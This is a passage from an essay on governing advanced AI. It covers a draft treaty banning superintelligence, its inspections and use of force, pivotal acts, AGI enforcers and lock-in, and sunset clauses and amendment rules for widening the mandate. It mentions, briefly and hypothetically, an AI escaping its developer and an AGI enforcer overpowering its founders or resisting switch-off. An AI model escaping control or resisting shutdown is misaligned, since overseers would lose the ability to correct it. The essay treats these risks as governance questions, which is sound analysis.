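Once existing models are good enough to do AI research themselves, inspectors would have to control how people use trained models as well as whether they train new ones. That would require knowing what people ask their AI systems to do. In August 2025, the authors thought that existing models were probably not yet that capable, but models have improved a great deal since, and that judgement may no longer hold. A ban that begins before such models exist can be much less intrusive, which is a reason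 to start early.

### Inspection, force and withdrawal

A state that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. However, an executive council would have to approve each one by consensus, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would have to rely heavily on its own intelligence services to detect cheating by the other, and those services would receive everything the technical body learned.

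If diplomacy and sanctions failed, a member state could take "Protective Actions": sabotaging, seizing or bombing the hardware, even in a country that had never joined. The force would have to be proportionate and stop once the threat was over, and nobody could use it as a pretext for annexing territory or changing a government. The council would review each attack, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably also block a finding against itself.

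A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its large sets of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other states could attack it, so leaving the agreement would not free a country from the ban. These terms were written with North Korea in mind, which left the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and tested a bomb in 2006. The world has survived a few extra nuclear states, but in the proposal's view it might not survive a single superintelligence. If that is right, a ban that any country could escape would be almost worthless.

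Only the prohibition on building superintelligence itself stays strictly within a narrow mandate. Each of the supporting rules restricts something that the mandate was supposed to leave to people:

| Rule in the draft | What it restricts besides AGI | What people could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Competition between companies | How to use existing models and train small ones |
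| Monitoring of chips | Commercial and military secrecy | What to run, if inspectors can verify it |
| Research restrictions | Science, publishing and teaching | Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery |
| Tracking of researchers | Privacy | Where to work, outside prohibited research |
| Force against violators | War and national defence | Who governs, and where borders lie |
| Surrender of chips on withdrawal | National industry | Whether to belong to the coalition |

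Even so, the coalition would have no say over elections, religion, the ownership of asteroids or the rights of digital minds. Most people would rarely meet an inspector in the early years. A narrow mandate would restrict people far less than a broad one enforced with the same determination, but much more than one might expect from a single prohibition.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling superintelligence, a much greater danger to freedom. If those are the alternatives, this is a strong reason to accept the ban, but supporters should defend it as a large intrusion worth making.

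### One enforcer or many

The need for force raises the question of who should use it. In two posts from 2022, Andrew Critch argued that no single company or laboratory should plan to. He argued in the first, and again in the second, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, that such a plan does harm before anyone carries it out. If a laboratory meant to burn everyone else's processors, its rivals would fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, so they would hurry to build AGI first and carry out plans of their own. The laboratory would also need employees willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might take the AGI and use it against the company.

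Some defenders of pivotal acts reply that companies already have many reasons to race, so one more makes little difference. They also think one capable team is far more likely to succeed than the world's governments acting together. In 2022, governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, although everyone understands plagues and no large industry depends on that research. AGI is harder to understand and much more profitable. This is a serious reason to doubt that governments will act in time, but it doesn't show that a laboratory could do better once governments noticed its plan.

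Critch would rather have many states and companies each make part of the change. In his example, they make the internet much more secure and install devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers that seem to be running rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several institutions designed, built and installed the devices separately. Nobody would then have to fear that one group was about to transform the world on its own. He thinks this would be safer and more practical, though he doesn't predict that it would succeed.

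Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had talked about burning processors to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Other readers pointed out that a system able to recognise rogue AI would be complicated, and therefore probably hackable. They also asked what would happen if the AI seemed to be in Russia or China, since firing a pulse weapon into another country could look like an act of war.

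Dividing the work between many institutions would not reduce the monitoring and force that a ban requires. It might make people less afraid of how these powers will be used, but only if the institutions cooperate. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a world in which great powers hold back AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They rate the risk of war in that world as high, even though enforcement is divided among several countries, and as low if the same countries agree to a halt. If their ratings are right, Critch's proposal is safer mainly when the participants have agreed beforehand on what they will stop and how.

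This supports Haydn Belfield's preference for an agreement between states before anyone deploys AGI. The MIRI draft shows what such an agreement might look like, but also how much states would have to negotiate. Belfield gave New START as one example of quick arms control, but Scher and colleagues note that the original START treaty took nine years of intermittent talks. They suggest that states could begin with joint declarations and confidence-building measures, then add restrictions as trust and political will increased. A partial agreement would not gain much time, however. They guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

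### A halt in stages

Governments may not want a ban yet, so Barnett and Scher ask them to prepare for one by building an "Off Switch", their name for the necessary laws, institutions and technology. This would let governments impose a ban later without committing to one now. That is a good approach as long as AGI doesn't become so cheap to build that it can't be controlled before anyone uses the switch.

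If governments did use it, they would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI that had escaped from its developer. They would then pause development for months or years while they set up lasting controls. Finally, they would impose a moratorium, which might last for decades, until researchers had good reason to think that development could safely resume. The halt might have to cover the use of powerful models as well as their training.

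Barnett and Scher rate the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war as low under a halt, but they rate the risk of a harmful lock-in as medium, the same as under light regulation like today's. These ratings are their own judgements and assume that the halt is a shared project in which every country has the same obligations. They would expect a greater danger of tyranny if one country gained a decisive lead and imposed the halt on everyone else. They also admit that a halt is not a complete strategy, and they largely leave it to others to work out how development should restart.

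Nothing like this halt or the draft agreement is in force. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for an agreement did not exist. American export controls restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to dozens of countries, but they don't limit what an American company may train. A 2024 agreement between the United States and China restricts AI control over nuclear weapons, but that has little to do with building AGI. The strictest restraints are voluntary, such as OpenAI's partial pause after the Hugging Face incident, which the company could end when it chose and its rivals didn't have to join.

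### A ban that outlasts its reasons

A treaty might be too weak to last, but an AGI enforcer could keep a ban in place for far too long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) write in *AGI and Lock-in* that an extremely stable institution would have to preserve information about its purpose, carry out its intentions and prevent disruption.

MacAskill and Assadi imagine an AGI that upholds a stored constitution. Such an AGI could preserve an institution's purpose and carry it out. If it were powerful enough, it could also put down rebellions and keep out foreign armies. Van der Merwe and Stafforini summarise the argument in their newsletter *Future Matters*, writing that such institutions could survive for millions or even trillions of years if a significant fraction of the world's powers agreed to set them up and give them the means to defend themselves against outside threats.

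A worldwide AGI enforcer would have those means from the start. Finnveden's definition of lock-in, quoted in *What is lock in*, applies to any property of the world, so a ban that nobody could ever lift would also be a lock-in. The enforcer's founders would have settled a large part of the future themselves, even though they wanted to stop anyone from settling it too early.

The people who define the ban might not know everything it would prohibit. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude harmless software such as spellcheckers. A machine that enforced a fixed definition forever might prohibit useful software while missing an AGI built in an entirely new way. If the machine could revise the definition by itself, its single prohibition might grow to cover most computing.

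A coalition of states without AGI is much less likely to keep a ban in place for thousands of years. Officials retire, governments change, and allies fall out. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of unlimited duration banning most of their intermediate-range missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. A ban on AGI that lasted 32 years might give people enough time to solve the alignment problem, but it would fall far short of what Ord wants for the long reflection. Founders who wanted thousands of years would probably have to rely on an AGI enforcer, and they would need to be sure that people could still switch it off at the end.

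## Could the mandate start wider, or widen later?

Founders have several options between forbidding only rival AGI and adopting a broad mandate. They could forbid a few other irreversible harms from the start, or add moratoria on matters such as claims in space. They could begin by forbidding only rival AGI and give people a procedure for adding prohibitions later. They could also keep the single prohibition and require the enforcer to warn people about other dangers it finds.

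### More than the absence of AGI

MacAskill's idea of viatopia is one reason to want more than a narrow mandate. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes it as a temporary stage at which society is heading for a near-best future, without having to know yet what that future is. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still benefit from a good education, and MacAskill thinks a society can prepare in much the same way. He provisionally says such a society needs things like material abundance, the ability to avoid war and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He also wants a wide variety of futures to remain possible, better arguments to win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

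A ban on rival AGI provides only a small part of this. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill defines a viatopia as having at least half the expected value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Suppose an enforcer stops rival AGI but leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a plague kills everybody. If people planned to live with that risk for more than about 690 years, they would fall short of this standard even if the survivors were certain of the best feasible outcome. Like Soares, MacAskill thinks reflection could be much quicker than that, but he is counting on help from superintelligence, which a ban might keep people from having.

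However, the enforcer doesn't have to provide everything on the list, since governments and companies already produce wealth and organise debates. MacAskill mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" as one possible viatopia. In it, many communities pursue their own ideals, people may leave any community, and nobody may impose an ideal on others. Somebody would still have to stop communities from conquering their neighbours or locking their members in. If ordinary governments couldn't, the enforcer would need at least these two extra prohibitions.

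### A short list of irreversible harms

Preventing a plague that could kill nearly everyone is the obvious first addition to the mandate. If founders add it at the start, the rule will exist before the weapon does, and states can agree to it before they know which of them will lead in biotechnology.

The list should be short because each addition might be a mistake. If each item has an independent 5 per cent chance of proving seriously wrong and can't be removed later, a list of two has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious mistake, and a list of ten has about 40 per cent. But a short list can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

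The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has sketched commitments that avoid this problem by allowing intervention only when a harm is large enough. They are for a group that can build an aligned superintelligence alone but can't organise a multinational project. On Earth, the group would obey international law, and local law where it is consistent with international law. It could break the law only if absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. It would stay out of international conflicts except to prevent massive violations of international law and human rights. It would use superhuman persuasion only to support valid conclusions with valid arguments, and never against the interests of the person it was persuading.

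Kosoy's group would do much more than a narrow enforcer on some matters. It would build colonies in space and invite most people on Earth to move there, which would settle part of the question of who gets to use space. It could also offer a place there to prisoners who face execution or abuse. But the group would restrain only its own use of persuasion, so companies and governments could go on manipulating people.

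A rule based on scale can cover unforeseen dangers, but somebody has to judge when a catastrophe is close enough to justify acting. One reader of Kosoy's sketch worried about people who convince themselves that only a drastic act, such as starting a nuclear war to prevent superhuman AI, will save the world. Another asked whose idea of a person's interests the AI would use. It might persuade a North Korean soldier to leave for a badly paid job in the West, or to stay and raise his children in a poor dictatorship. The plan also needs an AI that can work out for itself how to act within the commitments. Kosoy thinks such an AI may be easier to align than a limited one, but MIRI's writers expect the opposite.

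### Rules with an end date

Founders who distrust their own judgement could make the additions temporary. MacAskill and Assadi, in their Forethought paper, suggest an explicit temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there. They also want reauthorisation clauses in major treaties, so that a treaty ends unless states approve it again. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill suggests a period of about 20 years, or one that ends after a certain amount of computation. A limit based on computation might suit a world with digital minds, which could live through centuries of experience in 20 years. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

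A limit could also start later. MacAskill suggests restrictions on space resources that begin only once an intelligence explosion is under way, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Until then, the restrictions wouldn't affect companies that mine a little ice on the Moon. He also suggests allowing travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only if inspectors can verify that its purpose is scientific. Inspectors would have trouble verifying the purpose of a probe that can build copies of itself, since it could survey a star system and then settle it.

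An end date can persuade states to join. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. After five years they started negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped bring in countries other than the United States. Similarly, *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) suggests that a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers extend it, affects whether lawmakers can reach the compromises needed to pass the law.

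But founders have to consider what happens after a rule ends. If a treaty on the rights of digital beings lapses because governments are busy with something else, millions of those beings might become property again. If a ban on claiming other stars lapses, ships might leave before anyone can restore it. A treaty could reduce this danger with a notice period, for example by forbidding launches for two years after the ban ends. A ban on engineered plagues is a bad candidate for any end date.

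### Do temporary rules end?

Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* that most of the temporary laws he studied from Israel's parliament, the Knesset, had expired, although many legal scholars assume that governments nearly always extend such laws. Temporary laws had also become more common, rising from 3.49 per cent of legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41 per cent in the nineteenth.

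American tax law is less encouraging. In the early 1990s, according to *Lasting Legislation*, fewer than two dozen fairly minor tax provisions had an end date. A decade later more than a hundred did, including some of the largest tax cuts in American history, and Congress renewed several important ones in 2010.

Emergency powers are a closer comparison for an enforcer, because frightened people would probably set it up in a hurry. Governments use sunset clauses especially for controversial laws passed quickly in a crisis, partly because an end date helps to calm critics (Westminster Foundation for Democracy, 2022). After the September 2001 attacks, Congress put an end date on some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers, then repeatedly extended them. Several lapsed in March 2020, when lawmakers were distracted by the spread of the coronavirus and the House of Representatives went home without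 voting on another extension. Nobody had to decide that the powers were no longer necessary for them to end.

Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, review case studies in which legislators often extended counter-terrorism laws without new information or further debate. In three experiments in Israel in 2016, they also asked members of the public whether the security service should be allowed to use physical force when interrogating Jewish Israelis suspected of terrorism.

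In the first experiment, 59.2 per cent of participants approved the policy when it was new, but 74.8 per cent wanted to extend it if it was already in force, even though nobody had told them it worked. Whether the policy had lasted six months or five years made no significant difference, so even a very short trial could create a lasting advantage.

Given three options, 43.8 per cent of a different group approved the policy for a limited period, 38.7 per cent rejected it and only 17.5 per cent approved it permanently. A government could therefore win a majority for a temporary rule that few people want to be permanent, then win a larger majority for keeping it. Motsenok and colleagues call this a slippery slope.

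Their evidence has limits. They asked ordinary citizens about one policy in one country, and legislators deciding on a moratorium might behave differently. Among people who saw only one duration, those shown the temporary policy were not significantly more willing to approve it than those shown the permanent one.

None of these studies measures the chance that a moratorium lasts too long, since lawmakers may renew a law because it is still useful or let it expire because it has done its work. The evidence suggests that temporary rules can end, but that rules made in fear are likely to stay. That risk may be acceptable, because a moratorium on a practice that could become permanent can be worthwhile even if there is a substantial chance that the moratorium never ends.

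The design of the end date also matters. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* concludes that sunset laws work best when lawmakers believe a law will really expire and must actively choose to renew it. In Texas, a commission reviews state agencies, and the law abolishes any agency that legislators don't vote to keep. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) counts 13 reviews there in 2024 and 2025. Unlike a Texas agency, which can't overpower the legislature, an enforcer might be able to overpower its founders, so an end date for its powers is credible only if people can still switch it off.

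Making renewal difficult also has a drawback. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on the permanent policy that would otherwise apply, and that laws can expire because of gridlock. If a temporary ban on claims in space ended, the permanent policy would probably be "first come, first served". The country with the best rockets would therefore have a strong reason to block renewal, and blocking is usually easier than winning a vote. However, *After the sunset* (2013) finds that temporary laws can go on affecting behaviour after they expire, so a lapsed rule may keep some of its force.

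### Letting people add prohibitions

If founders start by prohibiting only rival AGI and let others add prohibitions later, people can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw. They can also learn more about a practice before they forbid it, as supporters of a narrow mandate want. Which prohibitions they add depends on who can vote and how large a majority they need.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty with such a procedure. The United States and eight other founding members would build AGI together, and all members would agree not to carry out training runs above a set limit, initially 10²⁷ operations, elsewhere without the project's approval. The project could change the limit as people learned more about AI. The treaty would be interim, and members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of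 the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

Amendments would need two thirds of the votes. The United States would have 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them, which adds up to 67 per cent. The founders could therefore widen the mandate without any other country's consent, and nobody could widen it without the United States.

The American share of the vote might also be larger in practice. Companies may buy some of the remaining 23 per cent, but their shares carry no votes. If they bought all of it and only the other shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, slightly more than two thirds. The proposal also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree, which would prevent the United States from amending the treaty alone, but the draft treaty text omits that condition.

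This arithmetic shows how a procedure can fail to close a question that most people want closed. If the United States had nearly all the world's launch capacity, as some people expect, it would gain the most from free competition in space and could veto a ban on it. A procedure can also let people close too many questions, because a group that expects to lose power, like the shrinking majority in Cederborg's scenario, may add its favourite prohibitions while it still has the votes. An international vote is also unlikely to be quick enough to deal with a plague that spreads within weeks.

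### Warning without acting

A duty to warn about threats of mass death is the smallest change to a narrow mandate. It is most useful when governments, doctors or armies can act but don't know they need to.

A warning leads to no action, though, if nobody agrees on a response. It also gives power to whoever controls it, since the enforcer's operators could hide a danger from a rival or invent one to justify a war. Sending every warning to several governments at once would make favouritism harder, but a public warning about a new pathogen might reveal how to make it.

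Founders would have to decide whether the enforcer must search for dangers or only report those it happens to find. If it has to search, it becomes a worldwide intelligence service, which could discourage free deliberation.

### The designs compared

The table shows how each design might treat the five matters that a narrow enforcer leaves alone. The entries are examples, since founders could choose other rules.

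| | AGI plus a short list | AGI plus moratoria | AGI, with a procedure for additions | AGI, with a duty to warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The founders, at the start | The founders at first, then the states that vote on renewal | Whoever has a vote when a danger appears | The founders set the duty, and those who receive a warning choose the response |
| What happens if nobody agrees | The original list stays in force | The moratorium lapses | Only rival AGI remains forbidden | The warning goes out and nothing else changes |
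| Capture or entrenchment | Founders forbid what threatens them, and nobody can remove the rule | Officials renew from habit, or one state blocks renewal | A passing majority adds bans, or a powerful member vetoes them | Operators hide, invent or misdirect warnings |
| Weapons of mass death | Ban on plagues that could kill nearly everyone | Poor fit, because a lapse could be fatal | Possible, but too slow once an outbreak begins | Warnings to health agencies and several governments |
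| Seizures of political power | Ban only on coups against the enforcer's operators | Poor fit, because coups don't follow a timetable | Possible, though a junta may inherit its country's vote | Warnings could help a legislature or expose a resistance movement |
| Legal status of digital minds | Ban on tormenting them | Rights, or limits on numbers, that states must renew | New rules as people learn which systems can suffer | Reports of systems that may be suffering |
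| Claims to resources in space | Ban on irrevocable claims to other stars | Temporary ban on settlement | Possible, unless the leading space power has a veto | Notice of launches that could lead to a claim |
| Competition and persuasion | Left to people | Short trials of limits on particular techniques | Possible, but a ban could silence its own critics | Reports of secret campaigns, if people trust the operators |

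Founders can combine the designs. They could permanently forbid the worst plagues, temporarily ban claims to other stars, and leave elections alone. A single design for all five matters would be simpler to write but would suit some of them poorly.

### How easy should widening be?

States may accept an enforcer because it promises to stop AGI and leave everything else alone. They can't rely on that promise if the enforcer's members can add any prohibition by an ordinary vote. But if nobody can ever add a prohibition, people can't use the enforcer against a danger they discover later.

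Both problems get worse with time. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that members misuse the procedure to add a harmful prohibition. The chance that this happens at least once is about 39 per cent over 50 years and 87 per cent over 200. If the mandate is fixed instead, and each year has a 1 per cent chance of bringing a danger that only the enforcer could stop, there is the same chance that people will need the enforcer to have a power they can't grant it. Either arrangement might be tolerable for a few decades, but both look bad for a reflection that lasts for centuries.

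An enforcer's charter could not reassure anyone for long if it were as easy to change as Israel's Basic Laws, which set out the country's system of government. The Israel Democracy Institute's *The Frequent Changes to Israel’s Basic Laws* says that the Knesset amends them according to political whims. For example, the Knesset created a "rotation government", a fundamental change to the system, after only a few days of discussion.

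Requiring a larger majority helps, but it may not be enough if the same majority can adopt a rule and renew it. In the first Israeli experiment, the new interrogation policy would have fallen short of two thirds, while the existing one would have passed easily. A government that could impose such a rule for six months in an emergency might then have the votes to keep it. Motsenok and colleagues therefore suggest requiring a larger majority to extend a temporary measure than to adopt it. To cancel out the difference in their experiment, a rule that needed 60 per cent to begin would need about 75 per cent to continue. This would also make it easier for a minority to end a good rule, so it is better suited to practices that people can stop later than to those that could kill everyone.

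The treaty could also limit which subjects members may add to the mandate. It might allow new rules against threats of mass death and permanently exclude religion, elections and speech. States would then know that the enforcer couldn't take away what they cared about most. But an excluded subject might become dangerous, for instance if someone invented a form of persuasion that almost nobody could resist.

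Assurance also depends on the kind of enforcer. A treaty agency that wanted to police biology would have to hire biologists, open new offices and persuade states to admit its inspectors. Outsiders would see this and could object. An AGI might already be able to do the work, so a single change to its instructions could widen its mandate overnight. To give the same assurance, its founders would need to make the mandate harder to change than the agency's, and perhaps require a delay before any change takes effect. Forethought's proposal, though not its draft treaty text, would give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. A member could use its switch to stop an illegitimate expansion, but could also use it to end the ban if the ban depended on those data centres.

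Some additions to the mandate would be much harder to correct later than others. If members forbid a type of virus research and regret it, they can still meet, argue and repeal the rule. But if they forbid criticism of the enforcer, or take away its opponents' votes, the people who would have repealed the rule may no longer be able to. A procedure for widening the mandate should therefore exclude any prohibition that weakens people's power to repeal it, even one that a very large majority supports.
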